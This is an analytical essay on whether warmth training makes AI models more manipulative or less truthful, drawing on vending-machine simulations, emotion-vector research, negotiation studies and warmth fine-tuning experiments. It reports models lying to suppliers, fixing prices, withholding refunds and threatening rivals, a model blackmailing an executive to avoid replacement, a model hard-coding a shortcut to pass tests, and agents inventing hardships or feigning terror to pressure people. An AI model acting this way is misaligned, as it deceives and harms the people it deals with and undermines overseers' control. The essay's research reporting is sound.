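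Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, took this literally. Claude World, a site that summarised Andon's findings, reports that the model told a supplier it was a loyal customer and bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. In fact, it was also buying from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. It got a 40% price cut by lying. It also quoted competitors' prices for crisps, though those prices appeared nowhere in the simulation. In its review of the year, it listed not paying refunds among its successful strategies.

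In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel. In an invitation to one competitor, printed in the business magazine Inc., the model proposed $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, asked whether the competitor would be willing to price similarly, and added, "It benefits us all." Futurism reports that the model also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, later denied it, and sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to competitors desperate for stock.

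The model's lie to the supplier is stronger evidence that warmth is only a manner of speaking than its friendly cartel letter is. The letter's recipient would have gained from the deal, and the customers who would have paid for it weren't part of the correspondence. A model could therefore be sincerely considerate towards whoever it is writing to and still send that letter. But with the supplier, the model claimed a loyal relationship with the party it was deceiving.

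Andon Labs found similar conduct in two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. However, its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and that Andon found no instance of the other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour.

Opus 4.8 was sometimes very courteous when it showed the one bad habit that remained. When a competitor cut its prices, the model warned that it and its partner had deeper reserves and that the competitor would "bleed out first" in a price war. It added, "I genuinely don't want that for any of us", and asked the competitor to please restore its prices. A warmth classifier might well rate those sentences highly, even though the model was threatening the competitor to protect an illegal arrangement.

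Opus 4.8 was a poor trader as well. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half of what Opus 4.8 agreed to pay. Opus 4.8 also left its machine nearly empty and charged far more than its competitors for a Coke, so no one can say how much of the loss came from telling suppliers the truth.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) describes a partial return to earlier behavior. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

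In Andon's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The difference is suggestive at best, because with so few runs, two models equally prone to collude would show a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but Andon Labs calculate that its rate of coordinating emails was still more than double Opus 4.8's after allowing for this.

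A goal of making money does not make every capable model collude. GPT-5.5 had the same goal and the same invitations to collude as both Claude models, but it did not collude, and it finished ahead of them in these contests.

Claude Opus 5's results, in July, attracted the most attention. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the model invented competitors' quotes and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. It wrote that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar schemes. It also broke 11 truces with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

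The 11 truces are harder to interpret than the headlines suggested. A model that agrees to more truces has more to break, so a fair comparison needs to account for how many each model made. These truces were also agreements to keep prices up. When Opus 5 broke one, it betrayed a competitor and gave customers cheaper drinks. That makes it faithless, and manipulative if it never meant to keep the agreement, but the harm is less clear than when a customer doesn't get her refund.

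Treachery did not clearly improve results either. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* credits lying and broken deals for the model's record result of $11,182. That figure comes from the single-player version, where the model could lie to suppliers but had no competitors to betray. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol came first in the Arena with about $7,400 and Opus 5 came second with about $7,000. According to Retail Systems, GPT-5.6 Sol also betrayed its competitors, persuading them to agree on a minimum price and then immediately undercutting them.

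TechFeed reports that days before these results were published, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both reports may be accurate, because Zaman and colleagues found that a model's tendency to manipulate in one setting barely predicts what it does in another. A model could be truthful across most of a developer's tests and still lie to a snack supplier. A buyer who wants an honest negotiating agent should put more weight on tests that involve negotiating.

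### Who measured the warmth?

Nobody scored the warmth of any of these models. Anthropic says it trains Claude to respond warmly, but the results don't show whether that warmth led Claude to cheat. Testing this would require a colder copy of Opus 4.6 in the same market, and Andon did not run one. Comparing Claude with GPT-5.5 can't replace that test, because their developers made them differently in nearly every way.

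Deceptive bargaining was common in Claude Opus 4.6, almost absent in Opus 4.8, and back in Fable 5, though Anthropic presumably kept training its models to be warm throughout the spring and summer of 2026. If the models' tone stayed roughly the same, something other than warmth was driving the conduct. That would give some support to the view that warmth is only a manner of speaking, but the tone may have changed too.

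Another objection is that the prompt caused the cheating, since an agent told to do whatever it takes arguably has permission to lie. That is a fair objection to newspaper stories that portray the models as wicked, but it does little to weaken the view that warmth is only a manner of speaking. If strategy follows the goal while the tone stays pleasant, a ruthless prompt should produce a ruthless and pleasant agent. The prompt matters more for predicting what a company's own agent will do. The man selling his bicycle asked his agent for the best price it could get, which is a weaker instruction than Andon's, and nobody knows how much less lying it would produce.

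A real shop run under a milder instruction offers only a rough comparison. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model was told to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic describes the venture as close to success, with some curious failures. Sonnet 3.7 was much older than Opus 4.6 and its customers were real, so any difference in conduct might have come from the model, the instruction or the setting.

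These models often work out that they are in a simulation. A model that takes Vending-Bench for a game may be bluffing as a poker player does, and bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar in ordinary life. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If the model would have paid real customers, its behaviour in Vending-Bench is weak evidence of how ruthless it would be in a real shop.

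But the game explanation doesn't cover everything Fable 5 did. It would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, although the insurer was no more real than the customers. And earlier in the run in which it proposed a cartel, it had called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on the chance of detection rather than the severity of the harm. A false quote is harder to catch than a false insurance claim.

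Knowing about the simulation sometimes made a model behave better. Opus 4.8 turned down one proposal to collude because it was "probably against the rules", and some of its reasoning was about what punishments the simulation might include. Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused to collude on the ground that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. The two refusals look the same from outside, but Opus 4.8 would have less reason to refuse in a real market with no report button.

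More evidence from real shops would help settle this. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines that the company had installed in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and customers could write to them with requests. Researchers could run the same model under the same instructions in a real machine and a simulated one, and count the false quotes and unpaid refunds in each. The comparison would show how much of the misconduct is play.

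### Blackmail in a composed voice

The evidence so far comes from what models write and do. Researchers at Anthropic have also looked for emotions in a model's internal activity, and their results partly support and partly undermine the view that warmth is only a manner of speaking.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) begins with a list of 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding". The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activations, and picked out the pattern typical of each emotion. They call these patterns emotion vectors and can add or subtract them while the model runs, as with the steering direction *v* described earlier.

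The researchers checked that the vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user says he has taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. They changed only the size of the dose. As it rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector grew stronger and the "calm" vector grew weaker, before the model began its answer. Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything.

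The vector closest to warmth is "loving". When a user wrote that everything was terrible, this vector became active just before the model's sympathetic reply and stayed active during it. So the model's kind words have at least some internal counterpart. For negotiation, the important question is whether it affects anything besides the words.

For other emotions, the researchers tested this with a blackmail scenario. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. From the company's emails, it learns that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. (The released version, after further training, rarely does.)

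Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Weakening "nervous" also raised the rate, perhaps because the model hesitated less. A moderate amount of anger increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

The most direct evidence about tone comes from programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. It noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and it wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. Weakening "calm" increased this sort of cheating, and the model wrote outbursts in capital letters and expressed glee when the tests passed. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the writing stayed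 composed and methodical.

So the same rise in misconduct can come with a frantic or a calm tone. Anyone monitoring a bargaining agent by its tone would catch the misconduct only when the agent sounds frantic. Anthropic also warns developers that training a model not to express emotions may leave the underlying patterns in place and teach the model to hide them.

This result supports the view that warmth is only a manner of speaking, but doesn't establish it. The researchers changed a model's conduct without changing its tone, while on this view warmth training does the reverse. The first could be possible even if the second isn't. A person can stay polite while planning a fraud, but may find it hard to act loving all day without becoming a little kinder.

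A more serious objection to this view is that the emotion vectors affected conduct. Steering the model towards calm reduced its rate of blackmail from 22%. If its emotional side were only a matter of phrasing, the blackmail would have become politer but no less frequent. Warmth training might strengthen the "loving" vector, which might then affect how the model treats a buyer in trouble.

There are reasons to doubt that training a model to be warm would change how it negotiates. The emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, and they don't hold a steady mood over a long conversation. The "loving" vector could be strong while the bicycle seller's agent writes its congratulations on the new job and weak a sentence later when it settles on $85, so it would affect the congratulations but not the price.

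More positive feeling also doesn't necessarily improve a model's judgement about what to do. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model pairs of tasks from a list of 64, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. Steering the model with a pleasant emotion while it read an option made it like that option more. If the model were considering a lie about another buyer coming tonight, extra pleasantness might make the lie more attractive.

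Anthropic's summary gives results for desperation, calm, anger and nervousness in the blackmail scenario, but none for love. The obvious next experiment is to strengthen "loving" and see whether the model blackmails less.

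## The case that empathy is a tool for manipulation

When the bicycle's buyer mentioned the job she starts tomorrow, she revealed a weakness to the seller's agent. To exploit it, the agent has to notice that she cannot wait, and it will do better if it can also win her trust. Developers want both abilities in a caring assistant. People who hold this view say that warmth training makes a model better at reading and comforting people but doesn't give it the affective empathy that stops most people from abusing such skills.

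*Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023) argues that research on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising emotions and performing the right response, and has neglected affect, which could produce machines that behave like sociopaths. USC Dornsife, the college where some of the researchers work, explains that human sociopaths feel little concern for other people's pain but do fear what might happen to themselves. An AI system feels neither concern nor fear, so teaching it to predict emotions and perform sympathy gives it a sociopath's social skills without the caution. The researchers favour building machines that are themselves vulnerable, so that harm means something to them.

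This argument is too quick to infer a lack of restraint from a lack of feeling. People keep promises out of guilt, habit and respect for rules as well as sympathy, and in Cohen's study guilt predicted disapproval of false promises but empathy didn't. A model can also have restraints that don't depend on feelings. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud in Andon Labs' simulation, whether or not it felt anything for the insurer.

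Still, a model can read people well and treat them badly, as the "Dark Triad" models did. It is less clear whether training a model to be warm makes it more likely to do both.

### Head over heart

Research on human negotiators gives a reason to expect that the combination would help in a negotiation. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008) compared perspective-taking, which is close to cognitive empathy, with emotional connection, which is close to affective empathy and which they call empathy. In three studies, they measured the two as personality traits and also encouraged them experimentally.

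Perspective-taking helped negotiators discover hidden agreements, create more value and claim more of it for themselves. Empathy helped much less, and it sometimes made negotiators less likely to find a deal or reduced what they gained from one. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Pays to Know Your Opponent* sums up the advice as focusing on the head and not the heart.

A hidden agreement is one that the two sides can reach only by looking beyond the price. Suppose the buyer has just $50 and the owner won't accept less than $60, so no price works. If the owner finds out that the buyer is a decorator, he might sell her the bicycle for $50 and an afternoon's painting, and both would be better off. He would have found this deal by taking an interest in her situation, without deceiving anyone.

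So these results support the manipulation view less than they may seem to. They show that understanding the other side is profitable, but some of the profit comes from deals that benefit everyone. They also don't show that affective empathy is useless. The Glass Hammer's *When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart*, which describes later experiments by Galinsky and others, reports that perspective-taking works better than empathy when success depends on understanding an opponent's strategic intentions, but that both are useful in negotiation.

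More worryingly, a company that tests several versions of a negotiating agent and keeps the one that earns the most may, without intending to, choose the version that understands people best and is least moved by them.

### Happy buyers and angry buyers

Researchers have begun to treat emotion as something a negotiating model can use for gain. A first step is to check whether one model's emotional language affects its deal with another model.

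In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had language models haggle over 350 consumer products. They told each buyer and seller to show anger, fear, sadness, surprise or happiness, or assigned it no emotion, and tested all 36 pairings on five models.

| Buyer's emotion | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average discount when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 28.9% | 10.1% |
| None | 15.3% | 8.6% |
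| Fearful | 3.5% | 17.4% |
| Angry | 0.4% | close to zero |

The deal rates are low partly because the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost in half of the negotiations, so an agent that kept to its limits should have walked away from those.

Fearful buyers got the best prices when they bought, but they rarely bought anything. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough average discount per attempted purchase, counting failures as zero. Happy buyers did best on this measure, at 2.9%, compared with 1.3% for buyers with no emotion and 0.6% for fearful ones.

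Each emotion came with instructions about behaviour as well as tone. Happy agents, for example, were told to stay cooperative while aiming for strong margins. But Luca and colleagues also tried giving only the name of the emotion, and the deal rates were almost the same as with the full instructions. This counts against the view that warmth affects only how models speak, because changing the one word that named the emotion changed whether they agreed to deals.

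These results are not evidence of manipulation, though, because the study did not count lies or pressure tactics. A cheerful buyer may get more deals simply because it agrees more often. As far as these results show, the emotions were expressive rather than deceptive.

### How EvoEmo picks a mood

A manipulator may be charming at first, hurt when the other person hesitates and grateful at the end. In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a system that searches for profitable sequences of emotions like this. The system controls a buyer and doesn't change the language model's weights.

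At each turn, the system keeps track of the turn number, the buyer's current emotion and the prices offered so far. It has seven emotions to choose from: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. It chooses the next one from a table of probabilities with a row for each current emotion. A row for sadness might say that a sad buyer stays sad half the time, becomes fearful 30% of the time and turns happy 20% of the time. (These percentages are invented.)

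The system then turns the chosen emotion into an instruction such as "You feel [angry]", and the language model writes the buyer's message. The seller, another language model, replies. A third model decides whether the two have agreed, have broken off or should continue, and the negotiation can last up to 30 turns.

If there is a deal, the buyer's reward is

reward = *b* / (1 + log *n*)

where *n* is the number of turns and *b* is the buyer's saving as a fraction of the most it could have saved. (The full formula also has a constant multiplier.) If there is no deal, the reward is zero. Suppose that the bicycle's owner asks for $85, would go down to $60 and sells at $70. Then *b* is 15/25, or 0.6. If the deal took five turns, the reward is about 0.23, and if it took ten, about 0.18.

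Finally, the system improves its tables by a process modelled on evolution. It starts with 20 random tables and tries each in negotiations. Tables with higher rewards are more likely to become parents of the next generation. The system splices together the emotion sequences of two parents, replaces some emotions with random ones, and recalculates the probabilities. The best quarter of tables carry over unchanged, and the process repeats for five generations.

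As with Hua and colleagues' SocialRL, nothing in the reward depends on whether the buyer told the truth.

In one test, the search raised the average saving from 11.4% after one round of evolution to 41.7% after five, and cut the average number of turns from 9.5 to 6.0. Long and colleagues also report that evolved buyers saved more than buyers with no emotional instructions or with one fixed emotion, in all nine pairings of three buyer and three seller models. But the researchers used only 20 bargaining scenarios and tested the evolved tables against the same opponents they had used to evolve them, so the gains might be smaller against new opponents.

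In the part of EvoEmo that evolves, the buyer's next emotion depends on the buyer's last emotion and not on anything the seller has said. The language model does see the seller's messages when it writes its own, but the search only finds a good order in which to display emotions. EvoEmo is therefore evidence that performed emotion is profitable, but it provides little evidence about the value of understanding an opponent.

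### Groceries and medical bills

Some of the tactics in the EvoEmo paper were plainly deceptive. In one published dialogue, a buyer is instructed to aim for a price of $2,700 on a used car listed at $3,000. It offers $2,000 and says that this is "literally all I have left after my medical bills". It later says that paying $2,500 would leave it with nothing for groceries, then agrees to that price. In another dialogue, a buyer with a target of $108 for a chandelier says that $60 is all it can afford and that $85 would mean skipping meals for a month, but ends up paying $100.

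The buyer's prompt template gives only the product, the prices, some rules and an emotion, so the model made up the medical bills and the empty fridge. Its claims about what it could afford were also false, since it then paid more. Unlike the bicycle buyer, these buyers only pretended to be short of money.

The same template includes an instruction for the buyer to "use emotional tactics to influence seller", which invites manipulation even though it doesn't mention lying. Long and colleagues don't state whether the weeping buyers were following evolved tables or had a fixed instruction to be sad, so nobody can attribute these particular lies to the evolution.

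Some of the sellers invented deadlines and made false claims about demand, which the paper blames on the optimisation. This can't be right as it stands, because only the buyers evolved during the optimisation. The sellers were prompted to get the highest possible price. If they lied without any emotional training, this suggests that the models could already manipulate and needed only a goal that lying would serve.

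### A rescue robot with three advisers

*EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026) came closer to the cognitive empathy that worries Christov-Moore. Its system first labels the other side's emotion from the latest message, then gets recommendations from three agents on which emotion to show in response. One uses a table of payoffs for every pair of emotions. Another learns from rewards which emotions have worked. The third, the "coherence agent", prompts a language model to judge what would be psychologically plausible and appropriate. A coordinator gives more weight to the agents that have been reliable so far.

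The gains were uneven. In a disaster scenario, where a rescuer negotiates waiting times with injured survivors, GPT-4o-mini reached agreement 65% of the time with the system and 25% without it. In debt collection, its average outcome was nearly the same with the system (14.8%) as without it (14.5%). In surgical scheduling, it reached slightly fewer agreements with the system than without it.

A different measurement in EmoMAS is more useful here. In a version of the disaster negotiations where the survivors applied pressure themselves, GPT-5 checked whether the rescuer used deceptive or coercive tactics. It also judged how well the rescuer's emotions matched its offers.

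| What chose the rescuer's emotion | Manipulation, GPT-4o-mini | Manipulation, Qwen-1.5B | Emotions matched offers, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff table | 61.5% | 69.5% | 64.7% |
| Learning from rewards | 56.3% | 71.8% | 65.7% |
| Coherence agent | 42.4% | 53.6% | 90.2% |
| All three combined | 51.4% | 64.5% | 78.6% |

These rates are shocking for a machine talking to people trapped in a disaster, even simulated ones. The manipulation included exaggerated promises and pressure. But the differences between the rows count against the simplest version of the manipulation view, that emotional skill alone makes a model manipulative. If that were true, the rates should have been more alike. All of these rescuers used emotion deliberately, but the one that aimed for appropriate emotions manipulated least, and the ones that chose emotions for their usefulness manipulated most.

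The table has no row for the plain model, so it can't show whether adding emotional skill of any kind made things better or worse. The coherence agent behaved better than the full system but reached agreement with ordinary survivors less often, 46% of the time compared with 65%. A company that cared only about agreements would therefore have picked the full system, even though it was more manipulative.

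### Training a debt collector

Unlike the systems described so far, the one Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *EmoDistill* changes the model's weights, which makes it the closest of the four to warmth training. But it is also nearly the opposite of warmth training, because they regard the politeness of ordinary chat models as a weakness that opponents can exploit.

They first generated 8,000 negotiations in each of four domains, giving one side a random emotion from a list of 28, including anger, caring and love, at every turn. They used these negotiations to train a selector to pick the emotion most likely to lead to a good result in a given situation. They then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the best quarter of the messages, and trained it further with scores from a judge model that rated each message from 1 to 10.

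In debt collection, the collector's goal was to get the debtor to pay sooner. Long and colleagues measured utility as the share of the possible gain the collector obtained, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Debt collector | Utility |
|---|---|
| Large model, no training | 5.0 |
| Small model, no training | 8.8 |
| Random emotions | 40.6 |
| Small model trained without emotions | 38.4 |
| Small model, full training | 72.2 |

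Each score comes from only 20 test cases, but the full system also scored 65.1 on 100 new ones. In the other domains the advantage was smaller or absent. The untrained small model outscored the fully trained one in disaster rescue, 37.9 to 30.0.

Random emotions alone gave the collector more than half of the gain from 5.0 to 72.2. This suggests that much of the gain came from getting the model to drop its usual agreeable manner rather than from a subtle understanding of the debtor.

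The paper's instructions to the judge reward a collector that "reads the room" and can tell a debtor who has reached his limit from one who is stalling. They penalize "over-empathetic" language. They also penalize "empty threats the debtor recognizes", which seems to leave room for empty threats he believes. Training on these scores rewards cognitive empathy and penalizes anything that looks like affective empathy, which clearly illustrates the point Christov-Moore and colleagues make.

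The judge did not check whether the messages were true. In one highly rated negotiation, a debtor explains that a major client has gone bankrupt and asks for 159 days to pay. The collector first says it is "deeply terrified" that the recovery effort will collapse. In its next message, it calls the debtor's proposal an insult and threatens legal action.

The collector feigned terror as a tactic to change what the debtor did, and dropped it as soon as anger looked more useful, so it counts as manipulation by the definition used here. If a model has no feelings, any emotion it expresses is in some sense false, including its pleasure about a new job, but taking a polite congratulation literally is unlikely to make anyone pay more for a bicycle. The legal threat is harder to classify, since a creditor may well be entitled to sue.

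The record of this negotiation is also inconsistent. The published dialogue ends with the debtor refusing to pay within 45 days, but the paper lists it as a settlement at 10 days with a perfect score. Perhaps a final message is missing. If scoring errors like this were common, the collector's real gains would be smaller than the table shows.

Long and colleagues tested EmoDistill only on other models, and they say that nobody should use it to manipulate human users. They also present it partly as a defence, since an agent that understands emotional pressure might resist it better.

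### When a person is on the other end

People may respond to emotional tactics differently from models, and the evidence on people comes from outside bargaining.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2026) studied romance-baiting scams, in which a stranger builds intimacy with a victim over weeks of text messages before proposing a fraudulent investment. In a blinded experiment, participants exchanged messages for a week with either human operators or a language model. They trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its requests, compared with 18% for the human operators. A dishonest seller needs this kind of trust, and the model could produce it without, as far as we know, feeling anything.

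In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 occasions on which users said goodbye to apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. In more than a third of them, the companion replied with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss if they left. In experiments, replies like these increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

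The companion apps can be warm and manipulative in the same sentence. A companion that says it will be lonely if the user leaves sounds affectionate, and its maker benefits if the user stays. But one of the apps, Flourish, used none of these tactics, so a friendly companion can evidently let people go. The others probably manipulate users because of how their makers designed them or what their makers rewarded, rather than because of friendliness itself.

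### Skill and will

In nearly all of this evidence, the setup encouraged manipulation. EvoEmo's buyers had instructions to use emotional tactics, EmoDistill's judge rewarded leverage, and the scam experiment was designed to imitate scammers. These studies show that emotional language can be used to manipulate, but not that training a model to be warm makes it manipulate more often when nobody has asked it to.

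The evidence is also mixed on whether warmth training supplies this skill. The optimised systems used fear, anger and sadness at least as readily as kindness. In EvoEmo, buyers with a fixed negative emotion often got better prices than buyers with none. A model trained to be warm in every reply might be worse at this because it would be less able to turn cold when that was profitable. A model can also sound caring without reading people well, since acknowledging feelings partly traded off against interpreting a person's situation in Ha and colleagues' models. Warm training examples probably contain a lot of acknowledgement, which a model could learn to produce without getting better at working out what a buyer fears.

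Warmth training might well make people more likely to believe the lies a model already tells. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model lies in 20 out of 100 negotiations and buyers believe 8 of the lies. If the model still lies in 20 negotiations after warmth training but buyers believe 12 of the lies, 50% more buyers are deceived, although the model is no more willing to deceive. The fine-tuning described earlier, on dialogues graded for deception, did make a model's lies more successful, but that training didn't involve warmth.

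A model that is better at deceiving people could also become more inclined to do it if a developer then trains it further with a reward for profit. In the earlier bicycle example, lying in a warm voice raised the chance of a deal from 50% to 70%, which adds 0.125 to the seller's average score. Suppose that a cold seller closes the deal 45% of the time when honest and 50% when lying, because people are more suspicious of a curt seller. Lying then adds only about 0.03. Reinforcement learning would therefore give the warm model about four times as strong a push towards lying as the cold one.

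This is the manipulation view's most plausible explanation of how warmth could lead to ruthlessness, and it depends on buyers being more likely to believe a lie when it is told kindly. The romance-baiting experiment doesn't show whether they are, because it compared a model with humans, not a warm model with a cold one. To test this, researchers could have a warm model and a no-tone control tell buyers the same false story about another customer coming tonight, then compare how many buyers in each group raise their offer.

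## The case that warmth makes a model flatter and mislead

People often mislead each other out of kindness, as when they tell a nervous speaker that nobody noticed a mistake. A model that learned to sound warm from human writing may have learned this habit too. On this view, warmth training makes a model less truthful even when it gains nothing by lying and nobody has asked it to manipulate anyone. A company that trains its negotiating agent to sound warmer may therefore also make it less honest.

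This is the only one of the four views backed by a large experiment, in which researchers trained models to be warm and counted their errors. People disagree about what caused the errors and whether they are relevant to bargaining.

### Five warm models and their mistakes

Ibrahim and colleagues picked 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They balanced the sample between factual, creative and technical requests, requests for advice, refusals and other exchanges, so that the models would not specialise in one task or forget how to refuse. GPT-4o then rewrote all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies. Its instructions were to sound like someone's "closest and most supportive friend", with reassurance, validation and plenty of "we", but to leave the facts unchanged. The prompt appears in an earlier version of the study by Ibrahim, Hafner and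 Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o on these replies. They then asked the warm and original versions the same questions: 500 on trivia, 500 on common misconceptions, 500 from medical exams and 125 on conspiracy theories.

Each question came in several forms. In some, the user added a remark about their mood, their relationship with the model or how much was at stake. A sad user might write that nothing seemed to be going right. In others, the user also suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France.

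The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test. Warmth training added 7.43 percentage points on average: 8.6 on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The increase was 8.87 points when users expressed an emotion, 11.9 when that emotion was sadness, and 5.24 when they expressed admiration for the model.

When users suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the users also expressed an emotion. Sycophancy can explain only about 4 of the 11 points, because the warm models' error rate was already about 7 points higher when users offered no opinion to agree with.

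The averages also hide large differences between models. The 2025 version reports how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost through warmth training, averaged over the four tests.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Wrong answer suggested | Sad user, wrong answer suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
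| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Sadness made the losses much bigger in Qwen-32b and both Llama models, but not in Mistral-Small or GPT-4o. So a warm agent won't necessarily be least truthful with a distressed buyer.

Reports of these results give different figures. The study's abstract gives error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, which fits the worst cases in the table better than the average. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), reports 10 to 30% more mistakes, which is a different quantity. The figure in The Indian Express' *‘Warmer’ AI models are 60% more likely to generate errors* is the average relative increase. If a model used to get 10 questions in 100 wrong and now gets 17 wrong, its error rate has risen by 7 percentage points, or 70%.

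Ibrahim and colleagues checked other possible explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. These models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, and shorter replies tended to have more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.43 points to 6.99.

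In their most important check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, terse and emotionally neutral. The cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. The researchers conclude that warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, probably caused the additional errors.

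### Candour for closeness

Their explanation is that people soften hard truths, tell white lies and avoid contradicting each other to protect relationships. Caring phrases and evasions therefore tend to occur together in human writing, and a model that learns to produce more of the phrases may also produce more of the evasions. The hope for a kinder negotiator rested on the same argument that traits come in bundles, but this bundle includes a bad habit.

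The habit could also come from a later stage of training, in which people rate the model's replies. If raters prefer a pleasant reply to a correct one, the model learns to put harmony before truth, and warmth training may amplify that tendency. Ibrahim and colleagues offer both as possible explanations and leave testing them to future research.

Some warm answers fit this account well. The Oxford Internet Institute prints two replies to a user who thinks Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model answered that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm model invited the user to explore the subject together and wrote that many people believe he escaped. That sentence is misleading but true, because many people do believe it. It would score 1 out of 4 on the honesty scale that Miceli-Barone and colleagues use for negotiators.

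It's hard to see how some of the other wrong answers could comfort anyone. In the samples that Ibrahim and colleagues published in 2025, a user asked the warm version of GPT-4o for the deadliest war in which the United States took no part. The model chose World War II, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

The results on closeness also fit the account poorly. If warm models give up candour for closeness, users who tell the model how close they feel to it should get less truthful answers. But the effect of warmth training on these users' questions did not differ significantly from its effect on plain questions.

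Recent models also show a link between warmth and candour, though the evidence comes from prompting rather than training. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 500 conversations and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A system prompt telling them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven also committed more failures of warmth, and about half of the new failures were severe. In a smaller trial with four assistants, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of them colder. Because asking for accuracy also affected warmth, tone and truthfulness don't seem to be independent in these models.

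### Was it the warmth or the conversations?

Shi and colleagues argue that the training conversations are mostly to blame. ShareGPT consists of long, rambling chats, while the tests are mostly single questions with definite answers. Training on one kind of text can make a model worse at another, whatever the tone, so they added a no-tone control.

They rebuilt the ShareGPT data as a larger set of 15,870 conversations and trained three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size). Each model had a no-tone version, a warm version, and an "adaptive" version that matched its tone to the request. The adaptive replies were direct for factual and technical questions, firm when the user was mistaken, professional for medical and other high-stakes matters, and warm only for emotional ones.

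Both teams used trivia, misconception and medical questions. Averaged over these three tests and the three models, the no-tone versions lost 6.3 points of accuracy and the warm versions lost 5.9. Without the no-tone control, Shi and colleagues might have concluded that warmth costs about 6 points, which is close to what Ibrahim and colleagues found. With it, warmth seems to cost nothing on average. (It did cost Llama and Qwen an extra 4 points each on trivia, but the scoring there required an exact match, so a chattier wording could lose marks for a correct answer.)

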